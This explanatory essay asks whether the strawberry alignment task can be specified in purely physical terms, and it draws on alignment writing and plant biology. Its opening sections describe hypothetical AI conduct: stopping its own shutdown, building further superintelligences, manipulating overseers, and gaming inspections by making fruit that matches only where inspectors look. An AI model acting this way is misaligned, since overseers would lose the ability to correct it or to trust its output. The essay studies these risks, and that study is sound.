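# Can "copy a strawberry cell by cell, then stop" be specified in purely physical terms?

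## The strawberry task and the AI that knows only science and engineering

The strawberry task is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. An AI must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and do nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the task to separate two questions that people often confuse: whether engineers can get a powerful AI to do one particular thing at all, and what a powerful AI ought to do.

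The instruction mentions fruit, cells and a plate but not welfare or rights, and it reads like something a laboratory could turn into a measurement protocol. That makes it a natural test case for an AI safety proposal to build systems that know a great deal about physics, chemistry and biology but almost nothing about people. Such a system could take on the strawberry task if someone can state the task in purely physical terms. If every way of stating it depends partly on what people want, the system lacks knowledge it needs for the task.

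### Origin and wording

Yudkowsky explained the task in 2018 on the podcast of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. MIRI published the full transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. He told Harris that getting an AI to make the two strawberries already involves almost all of the difficulty of alignment. He wanted an example hard enough that the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology rather than use existing tools. (Commercial strawberry plants are already clones that spread by runners, but even berries on a single plant differ in size, shape and number of cells.) He also wanted something clearly possible, so that nobody could blame a failure on the laws of physics. Requiring a match only at the cellular level presumably helps with this, because molecules in living tissue move constantly and a molecular match would be lost almost immediately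 even if someone achieved it.

The example also had to be morally uninteresting. "This does not sound like a deep moral question," Yudkowsky said, contrasting it with the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. He thought the danger came from the AI's competence. An AI trying to make as sure as possible that the strawberries are on the plate has reason to build more superintelligences to help it, stop anyone from switching it off, and put giant fortresses around the fruit, because each step makes success slightly more likely. He estimated that getting two strawberries onto a plate without this kind of disaster would be 90 percent of the work of alignment, "if not 99%".

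In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky tells Harris that people who hunt for a clever English sentence are looking at the wrong part of the problem, though he does not claim that such a sentence is easy to make exact. He worries that present training methods do not reliably give a system the goal its trainers had in mind. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced humans who have hundreds of other aims and no explicit wish to spread their genes. The training problem would remain even if someone wrote the strawberry task down perfectly. The narrower question here is whether anyone could write a physical test for the task, on the generous assumption that an AI would faithfully pursue whatever test its builders gave it.

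In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry at the cellular level requires a capable AI. If the AI produces strawberries and not some other thing, its builders have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing further, that indicates that it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it keeps its impact low and lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Soares adds in parentheses that the AI might instead be very well aligned to "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". That phrase is awkward for a task whose appeal is its lack of human content, because it suggests that "nothing else" refers to a human idea of what counts as doing something, which physics may not supply on its own. Soares does not pursue the point, since his essay is about whether an AI's good behaviour survives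 a sudden growth in its abilities.

The wording has shifted over the years. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky used two short forms in the same answer, "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level" and "Put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the whole damned universe". A longer version now circulating online combines them and begins "Place, onto this particular plate here". The ending changed more. "Without destroying the universe" rules out only a catastrophe, while Soares's version, "Do nothing else", rules out everything beyond the strawberries. No AI could obey that literally, because it has to get its carbon, water and power from somewhere.

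The task is also ambiguous, because Soares, like most people, describes it sometimes as placing two identical strawberries on a plate and sometimes as duplicating a strawberry. An AI that has to make a matching pair may choose both strawberries. It can pick a small fruit with a simple structure, grow or assemble two of them under tight control, and never measure an existing strawberry. An AI that has to duplicate a given strawberry must record the state of every cell without spoiling the fruit and before it ripens further. Copying is easier to specify in one respect, because anything that matches a real strawberry cell for cell is itself a strawberry. The pair version needs a separate test for what a strawberry is, since two identical lumps of jelly also make a matching pair. An AI that can copy can also solve the pair version by putting the original and the copy on the plate, but an AI that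 can make a pair may not be able to copy. Here, "strawberry task" means the pair version, with copying as one way to carry it out.

### An AI without a model of people

Yudkowsky also helped describe the kind of AI for which a task free of people would be most useful. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment much of which he wrote, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited jobs for its user, one after another. The hope is that such an AI could be good enough with material objects and technology to do something of great importance, while its inability to think about minds in any depth would reduce several dangers. It would be less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to run simulations of people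 so detailed that the simulated people can suffer, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It would also have a harder time improving its own design, and it would not think about what distant alien intelligences might be planning.

According to Arbital, such an AI would still need most of the theory of safe genies, including corrigibility. Its designers would also need a reliable way to detect whenever it starts to model a human or anything humans have partly shaped. The strawberry task may run into this problem, because a plate is an artefact and the garden strawberry is a hybrid that arose in European gardens in the eighteenth century. An AI that asks why the fruit is so large and sweet might soon start modelling the people who bred it and the people who eat it.

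An approved class of models might still include crude models of people, for example as warm objects of about 70 kilograms that move around and break easily. We call an AI limited to this class a human-blind AI. It is capable in science and engineering but has no detailed model of human minds or preferences.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the fullest case for working in this direction. Much safety research tries to teach AI what people value from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that approval is only a stand-in for what people would want on reflection, and that an AI that knows well what people approve of can win their approval at the expense of what they would want.

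Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its makers first test it on made-up city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the makers should trust the AI depends on whether it has a model of human approval. Without such a model, a design that looks good to people probably looks good because it is good, but with one, it may look good because the AI has learned what people approve of. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the auditing process, meaning that each reveals more about the other, and the audit is no longer independent.

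Suppose, for example, that half of the designs an AI might produce are good, and that inspectors pass 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 90 percent of the designs that pass are good. But if the AI learns what impresses inspectors, so that 90 percent of its bad designs pass too, only half of the designs that pass are good, the same share as before inspection. Strawberries pose this problem too. Inspectors can't compare two whole fruits cell by cell, so they will rely on samples and scans, and an AI that understood inspectors could make two fruits that match only where people tend to look.

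Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. If engineers reject every system whose output looks flawed and keep debugging until one looks fine, they are selecting for outputs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from an AI that searches for approval every time it runs.

The other reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* concern what happens when something goes wrong. A good psychological model of the people in charge makes hacking, concealment and manipulation easier, and a system that models humans accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them. Bugs are also worse when they involve human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of an objective with its sign reversed. A strawberry-making AI with this bug would try to make two strawberries as different as possible,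 while an AI whose objective was a detailed account of human welfare would try to minimize that welfare. An AI that pursues even a silly goal without limit could still do enormous harm, so the example shows only that the very worst outcomes are less likely without human models, which is all Kumar and Garrabrant claim.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a related plan called STEM AI. Engineers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics problems, and would use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it was not reasoning about anything outside those subjects.

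A commenter on the Arbital entry thinks it improbable that anyone would accept the large loss of usefulness these proposals entail for the sake of safety. That has held true so far. The leading AI systems of 2026 learned from human text on a vast scale, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. The commenter also doubts that blindness to people would help much, because an AI that is under control only until it starts to think about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble another way. This is a fair objection to treating blindness as the main safeguard. It has less force against the audit argument, which applies even to a well-behaved system if its makers cannot tell how well it has done.

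A commenter on Soares's essay proposes the opposite approach, in which the AI learns its user's preferences directly. The commenter, who describes MIRI's approach as combining a narrow task, such as the strawberries, with corrigibility, objects that corrigibility is not a very natural property and has no clear definition, even an informal one. He or she thinks learning preferences would be easier, though MIRI thinks it would be harder. Kumar and Garrabrant treat the choice of whether to model people as nearly binary, and think designers should decide early and then either model people very well or not at all.

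### What a human-blind AI needs from its instructions

A person asked to "put two identical strawberries on this plate and do nothing else" fills in the details by considering what the speaker is likely to want. They understand that the berries' cells must match in arrangement as well as number, that using some electricity or slightly warming the room is fine, and that taking berries from a neighbour's garden is not. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* isolates a small part of the difficulty with the request "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". Even if theft and side effects are set aside and people know well enough what they mean by "strawberry", someone still has to convey that meaning to the AI.

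An AI that knows nothing about people cannot work out what a speaker probably meant, because that depends on the speaker's mind. If it asked its operators about doubtful cases and learned to predict their verdicts, it would begin to build a model of human approval, which its designers meant to keep out. A second AI that understood people could translate the request for the first one, but this would bring back all the risks of human modelling in a different machine. So people have to fill in the missing details of the request beforehand, without help from an AI that models humans. Kumar and Garrabrant count this among the main difficulties of their own proposal.

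The AI needs a specification from them, meaning a statement of what counts as success and what is forbidden, exact enough for the AI to apply without further judgement. Ideally it would consist of physical criteria, which are tests whose results depend only on measurable physical or biological facts and not on what anyone wants. It would also describe a job that ends. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* calls this a task limited in scope, which an AI can finish in a limited space and time with limited effort.

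Every criterion in a specification depends on human interests in the sense that people wrote it for their own reasons. If this alone disqualified a criterion, no AI could be given a physical task. But criteria can depend on human interests in several ways, and not all of them cause trouble for an AI that knows only science and engineering.

A criterion has *dependence of choice* when people picked it for their own purposes but applying it requires no facts about them. For example, a standard M6 bolt is 6 millimetres across and has a thread that advances 1 millimetre with each turn. Engineers chose those figures for human reasons, such as strength, cost and making one firm's nuts fit another firm's bolts, but a machine can check a bolt with only the figures and a gauge.

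"Keep the room at a comfortable temperature" differs from the bolt example. A thermometer gives the temperature, but whether 21 degrees is comfortable depends on who is in the room, what they are wearing and whether they are asleep or moving furniture. This is *dependence of content*, meaning that nobody can apply the criterion without facts about what people want. A human-blind AI cannot follow such an instruction as it stands. Its operators can replace "comfortable" with "21 degrees", which makes the instruction resemble the bolt example. But the number then stays at 21 when the furniture movers leave and a newborn baby arrives.

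The hardest cases are criteria that look purely physical. A building code of the 1950s might specify how long a steel beam had to withstand a fire, and an inspector could check this without considering anyone's preferences. A builder who sprayed the beam with asbestos passed, but the people in the building breathed in fibres that the code's drafters had not provided for. This is *dependence of coverage*: an AI can apply the criterion without knowing human values, but judging whether the criterion rules out every outcome that matters requires them. The tests don't reveal such a gap, and it is more dangerous with a capable AI than with a builder. The builder knows roughly what a building is for and may hesitate to use a cheap material that makes the workers cough. A human-blind AI compares plans only by its tests, so if the easiest plan that passes exploits a gap in them, it has no reason to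 prefer another.

The parts of the strawberry task may depend on people in different ways. "Identical down to the cellular level" seems at first to be like the bolt, where we pick some quantities and limits, while "do nothing else" seems more like the building code. Whether the comparison to the bolt holds depends on what counts as one cell matching another.

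## Writing "identical down to the cellular level" as a biological criterion

A participant in an online discussion of the strawberry task remarked that "identical at the cellular level" is not a scientifically grounded concept. That seems right as a description of current practice. Biologists speak of identical genomes and identical twins, but they have no standard procedure for declaring two whole fruits identical cell by cell, presumably because nobody has needed one. The objection would be more serious if no such procedure were possible. One way to find out is to try to write one using only properties that instruments can measure.

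### Which cells count

The red flesh of a strawberry is the swollen tip of a stem, called the receptacle, rather than a botanical fruit, as *An eFP browser for visualizing strawberry fruit and flower transcriptomes* explains. The true fruits are the achenes, the "seeds" on the surface, each of which is a fertilised ovary with a single seed inside a protective wall. A medium-sized strawberry has about 200 achenes, according to Cal Poly's *Test your strawberry anatomy skills, Part 2*. Under the skin, a fleshy outer zone called the cortex surrounds a spongy core called the pith. Strands of conducting tissue called vascular bundles run from each achene into the pith. Szymański (2013), in *Anatomical investigations of the strawberry (Fragaria grandiflora Ehrh.) receptacle*, distinguished three systems of these bundles.

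A comparison of cells has to start with a list of the cells it covers, and it isn't obvious whether that list should include some parts of a strawberry, such as the embryos in the achenes. The flesh and the achene walls grow from the mother plant, so their genome is the same in two berries from one plant. But each embryo comes from its own fertilisation, so nearly all of the roughly 400 embryos in those two berries are genetically different.

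Whether a difference in DNA matters depends on how one reads "but not molecular". Such a difference is molecular, so a lenient definition could ignore it as long as matching embryos have the same kinds of cells in the same arrangement. A strict definition would require matching embryos to share a genome. An AI could meet it by crossing two fully inbred strawberry lines, since all the seeds would be genetically alike.

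Dead cells raise a different problem, because the cells that carry water die as they mature and leave hollow tubes with stiffened walls. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Spatiotemporal Multi‐Omics in Peach Fruit Unravels a Metabolic Niche*, saw such tubes forming in week-old peaches, which belong to the same plant family as strawberries. Under a definition that covers only living cells, two "identical" strawberries could have quite different water-carrying tubes. A definition that also covers dead cells has to match them by shape and place alone, because they no longer have a nucleus or any gene activity to compare.

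Each achene also carries the dried remnant of a pistil, the female part of the flower, and Strawberry Center's *Strawberry anatomy* (2025) notes that these remnants break off at the slightest touch. If the definition included them, two matching strawberries could stop matching while the AI was setting the fruit down on the plate.

Ordinary strawberries carry bacteria, yeasts and mould spores on their skin, and these are cells too. Some bacteria divide in under an hour, so nobody could keep two populations matched for long. The specification can either limit the comparison to cells that descend from strawberry tissue or require both fruits to be sterile. A capable AI might well grow sterile fruit under either rule, because a fungal infection in one fruit would ruin the match.

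People have to make all these decisions and could reasonably make them differently. But once they write "strawberry cells, living and dead, without the dried pistils", a machine can apply the rule without any information about why anyone wanted it. In the terms introduced earlier, this is dependence of choice, as with the M6 bolt.

### From equal counts to matched cells

The weakest useful requirement is that the two fruits have the same number of cells. Cheng and Breen (1992), in *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, separated the cells of the receptacle with enzymes and counted them. A ripe fruit had on average 0.72 million cells in the small variety Tillikum (3.8 grams), 1.96 million in Tristar (11.5 grams) and 2.94 million in Selva (15.6 grams). In all three, the average cell had a volume of about 6 million cubic micrometres, the volume of a ball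 a little over 0.2 millimetres across.

Few pairs of strawberries would have exactly the same number of cells, but requiring equal counts still allows absurd matches. A long thin fruit can have as many cells as a round one. The suspension of loose cells in Cheng and Breen's laboratory had the same number, apart from losses, as the fruit it came from.

What the count leaves out is arrangement. To capture it, the criterion needs a *cell correspondence*, a one-to-one matching that assigns every cell of one strawberry a partner in the other. A useful correspondence preserves contact: if two cells touch in the first fruit, their partners touch in the second, and if they do not touch, neither do their partners. One can picture each fruit as a network with a dot for every cell and a line between cells that touch. The two networks then have to have the same structure, a relation that mathematicians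 call isomorphism. The loose cells fail at once. ("Touch" needs a definition too, such as sharing at least a certain area of wall.)

However, a network of cell contacts doesn't include sizes or directions. Stretching a strawberry to twice its length without breaking any contact between cells would leave its network unchanged. A mirror image also has the same network, which is a realistic concern because achenes sit in spirals that can wind either way. The criterion therefore has to compare positions as well. It allows shifting and rotating one fruit to line it up with the other, but not reflecting it.

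Five cells can be paired with five others in 120 ways, and for 3 million cells the number of ways to match them all has many millions of digits. The criterion requires only that one of these matchings works. To make the search manageable, one can line up the fruits and try pairing each cell with the cell nearest the same position in the other fruit.

### Worms have a natural correspondence and strawberries do not

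In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, biologists can match cells between individuals by name. The worm is transparent and about a millimetre long, and its body develops by almost the same sequence of cell divisions in every individual. The biologist John Sulston and his colleagues followed those divisions under the microscope from the fertilised egg to the adult. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 somatic nuclei (those outside the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm), and each has a name that records its ancestry.

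Some of the worm's cells are also hard to match between individuals. In the developing hermaphrodite, two particular cells have the same potential, but one becomes the anchor cell, which organises the egg-laying opening, and the other goes on to form part of the uterus. Which cell takes which role is nearly random, so in about half of all pairs of worms, biologists can match these cells by ancestry or by role, but not both. The number of germ cells also varies between worms. Much of the skin is a single fused cell with about 140 nuclei, so biologists count nuclei instead of cells. Anyone who wanted to declare two worms identical would still have to choose a small number of conventions for such cases.

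Plant organs are much less helpful. A plant cell's role depends mostly on its position and only loosely on its ancestry, and the number of cells in an organ is not fixed. Cheng and Breen found that the differences between their three varieties were already present when the flowers opened. Cell division then continued exponentially for 10 days and stopped by the 15th day, though not at a set number of cells. The average cell grew to 12 times its volume at flowering.

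Chance adds to the variation, because a strawberry's flesh depends partly on which ovules are fertilised during pollination and which seeds insects eat. *Auxin Coordinates Achene and Receptacle Development During Fruit Initiation in Fragaria vesca* (Tian, Xin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in woodland strawberry, a wild relative of the garden strawberry, the fertilised ovule inside each achene makes auxin, a growth hormone that helps the receptacle swell. Unpollinated achenes contribute less auxin. *Strawberries and Caneberries*, published by UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural service, cites a 1950 paper by J. P. Nitsch that found a straight-line relation between a fruit's weight and its number of fertilised achenes. It also describes a 2022 field trial of insecticides against lygus bugs, which feed on the young seeds. Fruit averaged 22 grams in plots treated with an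 effective insecticide and 16 grams in untreated plots.

Two clones on neighbouring stalks will therefore almost never have a full cell correspondence. The criterion is still meaningful, because a pair will pass only if someone has built or grown the two fruits to match, which is what the task requires.

### Cell types and cell states

Matching contacts and positions is still not enough, because a cell full of red pigment in the original could be matched with a green cell of the same shape and position in the copy. The criterion also needs to compare cell types, and the objection that cellular identity lacks a scientific basis is stronger here.

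Plant biologists now define cell types largely by gene activity. *Application prospect of single-cell and spatial transcriptomics in horticultural plants* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers break a tissue into single cells and read the RNA in each one to see which genes are active. Software groups cells with similar readings into clusters. The researchers label each cluster by its marker genes, which are known to be active mainly in a particular tissue, such as skin or conducting tissue. Breaking up the tissue loses each cell's location, so a newer group of methods, spatial transcriptomics, reads the RNA in place on a thin slice.

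Lee, Illouz-Eliaz and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell, spatial transcriptomic atlas of the Arabidopsis life cycle*, applied both methods to thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, and profiled 432,919 nuclei from ten stages of its life. They distinguish a cell's type from its state, which is a variation in the cell's molecules that does not change what it can develop into. Two cells of the same type can be in different states because of their age, their phase in the division cycle or their response to the surroundings. Lee and colleagues use "molecular identity" to mean the gene activity that determines both a cell's type and its state.

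That distinction is useful for strawberries, because two flesh cells can be of the same type while one is further along in ripening. The results also depend heavily on how finely researchers group the cells. Lee and colleagues obtained 183 clusters and could label 138 of them, though some labels named a region of the plant or a broad state, such as "dividing cells", rather than a type. Grouping the cells again within each cluster produced 655 subclusters. Two cells can therefore be of the same type on the coarse list and of different types on the fine one, and there is no biological reason to call either list the correct one.

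For strawberry fruit, the lists are cruder. Liang and colleagues collected 174 plant studies that used these methods up to June 2025, and the only one on strawberry dealt with leaves infected with grey mould. That study, *Development of a single-cell atlas for woodland strawberry (Fragaria vesca) leaves*, included readings from 15,039 cells of uninfected leaves. *Strawberry atlas* (Odagiri, Thagun and colleagues, 2026) sorts 233 RNA samples of woodland strawberry into only nine tissue categories, one of which is "late fruit", and each sample averages over many cells. The eFP browser is finer but still divided by tissue, with separate readings for cortex, pith and three parts of the achene.

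Liu and colleagues call their peach atlas the first spatially resolved resource of its kind for any fruit in the rose family, which includes strawberries. The atlas distinguishes nine tissue clusters in very young fruit. The labels given to clusters can depend on the software. *Single-cell and spatial transcriptomics reveals the spatiotemporal trajectory of the small peptide* reports 26 clusters in the fruit wall of pitaya, or dragon fruit. Two labelling programs left some of these clusters ambiguous, and the researchers needed two more programs to settle where they belonged.

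A specification can deal with these problems by naming one reference list of cell types and one procedure for assigning cells to them, including the software version. It could also drop types and compare gene activity directly. A machine can apply either rule without information about what anyone wants. The types on the list would reflect real differences between cells, though people would have chosen how finely to divide them.

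Gene activity fits poorly with the words "but not molecular", because RNA consists of molecules. Requiring equal numbers of every RNA molecule in partner cells would go beyond the task. It would also be nearly impossible to check, since Lee and colleagues counted only 916 RNA molecules in the median nucleus, and a second reading of the same nucleus would have given somewhat different numbers by chance. The criterion is best read as requiring similar overall patterns of activity in partner cells. The cells also have to be compared at the same moment, because gene activity in a ripening fruit changes from day to day, and in many plant cells from morning to evening.

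### The criterion as a formula

These pieces fit together as follows. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of cells that the comparison covers in the two fruits. For a cell *a*, let *T(a)* be its type, *x(a)* the position of its centre, *V(a)* its volume and *g(a)* its pattern of gene activity. Let *f* be a cell correspondence from *A* to *B*, and let *R* be a shift and rotation that lines up the first fruit with the second. A cell *a* matches its partner *b = f(a)* when all of these hold:

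- *T(a) = T(b)*
- the distance between *R(x(a))* and *x(b)* is at most *ε₁*
- *|V(a) − V(b)|* is at most *ε₂* times the larger of the two volumes
- *d(g(a), g(b)) ≤ ε₃*, where *d* measures how far apart two patterns of gene activity are
- the partners of the cells that touch *a* are exactly the cells that touch *b*

The three values of *ε* are tolerances, the largest differences that still count as "the same". Dead cells skip the test of gene activity. The strict criterion is then:

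*A* and *B* are identical if *|A| = |B|* and, for some *f* and *R*, every cell in *A* matches its partner.

A toy fruit of five cells shows how this works. In fruit A, a central conducting cell touches four others, which form a ring around it. The ring cells are, in order, skin, skin, flesh and flesh, and each touches the next. Fruit B has the same layout. Suppose the tolerances are 10 micrometres for position, 5 percent for volume and 0.10 for gene activity, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern.

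| Cell | Type | Volume in A and B (million µm³) | Volume difference | Shift (µm) | Distance in gene activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | skin | 1.00, 1.04 | 3.8% | 4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | skin | 1.00, 0.98 | 2.0% | 7 | 0.05 |
| 3 | flesh | 6.00, 6.20 | 3.2% | 3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | flesh | 6.00, 5.90 | 1.7% | 9 | 0.04 |
| 5 | conducting | 0.50, 0.51 | 2.0% | 0 | 0.06 |

Every cell is within the tolerances and has the right neighbours, so A and B pass.

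Fruit C has exact duplicates of fruit A's cells, but with cells 2 and 3 swapped, so the ring now runs skin, flesh, skin, flesh. If one pairs skin with skin, the two skin cells that touch in A get partners on opposite sides of C, where they do not touch. If one pairs the cells by place, two of the five have a partner of the wrong type. No correspondence avoids both problems, so A and C fail the criterion. They still have the same number of cells of each type, the same total volume and the same total gene activity. Odagiri and colleagues' data would allow only a comparison of tissue averages, which could not distinguish A from C.

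Tolerances also mean that, unlike in everyday use, two cells can both be "identical" to a third but not to each other. If three cells have volumes of 100, 104 and 108, then with a tolerance of 5 percent the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. This does not matter for a single pair, but an AI that made a copy of a copy would have to compare the last fruit with the original, because small permitted differences can add up.

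Choosing the tolerances is a separate problem, but measurement limits how small they can usefully be. In the strawberry leaf atlas, single-cell readings had a correlation of 0.86 with readings from whole leaves of the same kind. If *d* is one minus the correlation, the change of method alone produced a distance of 0.14, which would fail the toy test.

### Three million chances to fail

The strict criterion requires every cell to match, and a strawberry of 20 cubic centimetres has about 3.3 million cells, based on Cheng and Breen's average cell volume. Ripe strawberry cells are larger than the common round figure for plant cells of 100 micrometres across, which would give nearly 40 million. The true number may be somewhat higher than 3.3 million because Cheng and Breen divided the tissue's volume by the number of cells they counted, so air spaces and any cells that the enzymes failed to free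 would increase their average.

Suppose that two fruits match in every cell, and that a very good test wrongly rejects one matching cell in a thousand. The test will flag about 3,300 cells if each fruit has 3.3 million, and 40,000 if each has 40 million. If the errors are independent, the chance that the 3.3-million-cell pair passes the strict criterion is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3.3 million times, a number with more than 1,400 zeros after the decimal point. To give that pair even odds of passing, the test could wrongly reject only about one matching cell in 5 million.

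One remedy is to loosen the tolerances. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a tolerance of 3.3 standard deviations rejects one matching cell in a thousand, and a tolerance of 5.2 standard deviations rejects about one in 5 million. But real measurements tend to produce extreme errors more often than a bell curve predicts, because of dust, torn cell walls and software errors that count two cells as one. Wider tolerances also allow larger real differences in every cell.

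The other remedy is to allow a small fraction of mismatches, *η*. The criterion then becomes:

*A* and *B* are identical if, for the best choice of *f* and *R*, the share of cells that fail to match is at most *η*.

The test also can't require equal cell counts. If one fruit has an extra cell, the test leaves it unpaired and counts it as a mismatch. Under the contact rule, the cells it touches can also count as mismatches, because each has one neighbour too many. A cell in tightly packed tissue touches about 14 others, so one extra cell can cause about 15 mismatches. In the toy example, fruits A and C have a mismatch share of two in five, or 40 percent.

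A limit of 3,600 flagged cells in 3.3 million, or about 0.11 percent, would accept almost every perfect pair, since with independent errors the number of flags would rarely differ from 3,300 by more than 200. It would usually also accept a pair with 200 real mismatches. If those are scattered through the fruit, it is hard to see how they could matter to anyone. If they lie together, they fill a little over one cubic millimetre, about the size of a small spot of rot. The criterion can rule out such a cluster by adding a local limit, for example five flagged cells in any cubic millimetre. A cubic millimetre holds about 170 cells, so false flags alone would break this limit in only about one of every 2,000 perfect pairs.

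The same arithmetic is a reason to combine the genes into a single distance. Odagiri and colleagues' atlas covers 36,173 genes. If the test compared them one at a time, each with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, an average cell would fail on about 36 genes, and no pair of fruits could pass.

"Identical down to the cellular level" now has a definition that a machine can apply without a model of people. The definition includes a list of conventions, three tolerances and two limits on mismatches. It does not mention strawberries, and the most detailed plan that anyone seems to have proposed for the task takes advantage of that omission.

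### Growing two fruits to match

A forum commenter sketched the plan in reply to someone who thought people are deeply confused about how to make such a pair. The commenter thinks the task is extremely hard but not mysterious, and guesses that it would take a thousand researchers about a hundred years without advanced AI, with most of that time spent learning many small facts about one strawberry genome.

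The plan begins with genetically identical fertilised ovules, which might come from crossing two inbred lines. The researchers would learn to grow them into fruit away from any plant, as others have partly done with tomatoes. They would cut the genome down to the bare minimum that one could still consider a strawberry and adapt it to surroundings that hardly vary: darkness, constant temperature, weightlessness and a supply of auxin from outside. Perhaps the cells would be unable to divide without a trigger such as light. The researchers would then debug this "programmable strawberry" until it grew the same way every time, grow two and put them on the plate. (They would also have to preserve the plate, since the instruction specifies a particular one and it might have to last for centuries.)

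Researchers can grow a tomato by culturing the ovary from a tomato flower, because the fruit is a swollen ovary. In a strawberry, the ovule becomes only the seed and the flesh comes from the stem tip beneath it, so researchers would have to culture the whole base of the flower. If they took it from cloned plants, the flesh would have identical genomes without any crossing.

Another participant objected that the approach basically cannot work because growth is chaotic, so small differences between the two fruits would become large ones. No fixed recipe could keep them alike, and the fruits would need internal controllers to make adjustments as they grew. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. If one cell skips a division with five rounds still to go, it leaves 16 descendants where its partner leaves 32. Since the contact rule also counts the neighbours of missing cells, a few dozen such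 early slips could use up the whole allowance for mismatches.

In reply, the commenter proposed controlling the cells from outside the fruit. Light aimed at precise points would trigger each division, and other pulses of light would release auxin from an inactive form, so the cells would no longer regulate their own growth. The researchers would watch the fruit and correct the size, shape and orientation of cells before differences could spread. The commenter expected this exact scheme to fail and the researchers to find others along the way.

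The reply is sound in principle, because feedback can keep an unstable process on course, as it does when someone balances a broom on a fingertip. But if even half of a fruit's 3.3 million cells arise in the 15 days after flowering, the system has to steer more than one division per second in each fruit. Slower growth, which a light trigger allows, would reduce that rate. However, light scatters in plant tissue, so it would be hard to aim at a single cell in the middle of a large strawberry.

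A much easier solution is to make the strawberry smaller and simpler. The criterion for sameness does not specify size, so the AI can start from a strawberry like Tillikum, with 0.72 million cells, and keep shrinking it. Fewer cell types mean fewer ways to mismatch. Without embryos, there are no sibling genomes to match, and auxin from outside can replace the hormone that the seeds would have made. Without pigment or scent, fewer genes need the same activity in both strawberries. Each change improves the match without breaking a rule in the formula. The end result is two pale, seedless specks of a few hundred cells each, identical and descended from a strawberry plant.

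The commenter's plan stops earlier, at the bare minimum that one could still "consider" a strawberry, which depends on a person's judgement. A human-blind AI needs a test instead. The specification could require a certain size, a certain number of achenes with living embryos, the tissues shown in a textbook diagram, and a genome close to those of known varieties. Odagiri and colleagues' comparison of two lines of woodland strawberry gives an idea of how much natural variation such a test would have to allow. They confirmed 776 structural differences, which are stretches of DNA that one line has and the other lacks or carries in another form. Botanists count both lines as the same species, though only one spreads by runners. A genome cut down to its minimum would presumably lie far outside the natural range.

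These criteria are also physical, but each one excludes only the shortcuts its writer thought of. A fruit with the right size, seeds and genome could still be hard, bitter or poisonous if the AI found such fruit easier to grow in matching pairs. This is dependence of coverage, and it comes from the word "strawberry", not from "identical". Copying an existing strawberry avoids most of it, because the original replaces the list of criteria. But the copy has to match the original only in the properties the formula compares, and only within the formula's tolerances.

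## Whether the tolerances can be set without asking what people care about

The tolerances in the five-cell example were arbitrary, and so was the decision to compare position, volume and gene activity but not, say, acidity or cell wall thickness. If people can justify such choices only by what they want from two matching strawberries, then human wishes are part of the criterion before an AI measures anything. There is a well-known philosophical argument that likeness always depends on what people care about.

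### Likeness depends on a list of respects

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things alike is uninformative until someone names the respects in which they are alike. Any two things share some property and no two things share every property, so neither standard separates similar things from dissimilar ones. The judgement depends on which shared properties are important, and Goodman called importance "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". He imagined three glasses, one of water, one of colourless hydrochloric acid, and one of water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. Someone judging by appearance would group the two colourless liquids, while a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water.

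Counting every shared property equally does not remove the need to judge which properties matter, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

A small example contains the whole proof. Take a large strawberry, a small strawberry and a large pebble, and start with two predicates, "is a strawberry" and "is large". Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" gives eight ways to sort the three objects:

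| Predicate | Large strawberry | Small strawberry | Large pebble |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | yes | yes | no |
| large | yes | no | yes |
| strawberry and large | yes | no | no |
| strawberry but not large | no | yes | no |
| not a strawberry | no | no | yes |
| exactly one of strawberry and large | no | yes | yes |
| strawberry or large | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no | no |

The two strawberries share two predicates, "strawberry" and "strawberry or large". Each strawberry also shares two with the pebble. There can be no ninth row, because three objects allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of yes and no. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ patterns. A predicate true of two particular objects has "yes" for both, and the other *n* − 2 entries are free, so every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

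The tie breaks only if some predicates count more than others. If "strawberry" counts ten times as much as the others, the two strawberries are the most similar pair. If "large" counts ten times as much instead, the large strawberry is most similar to the pebble.

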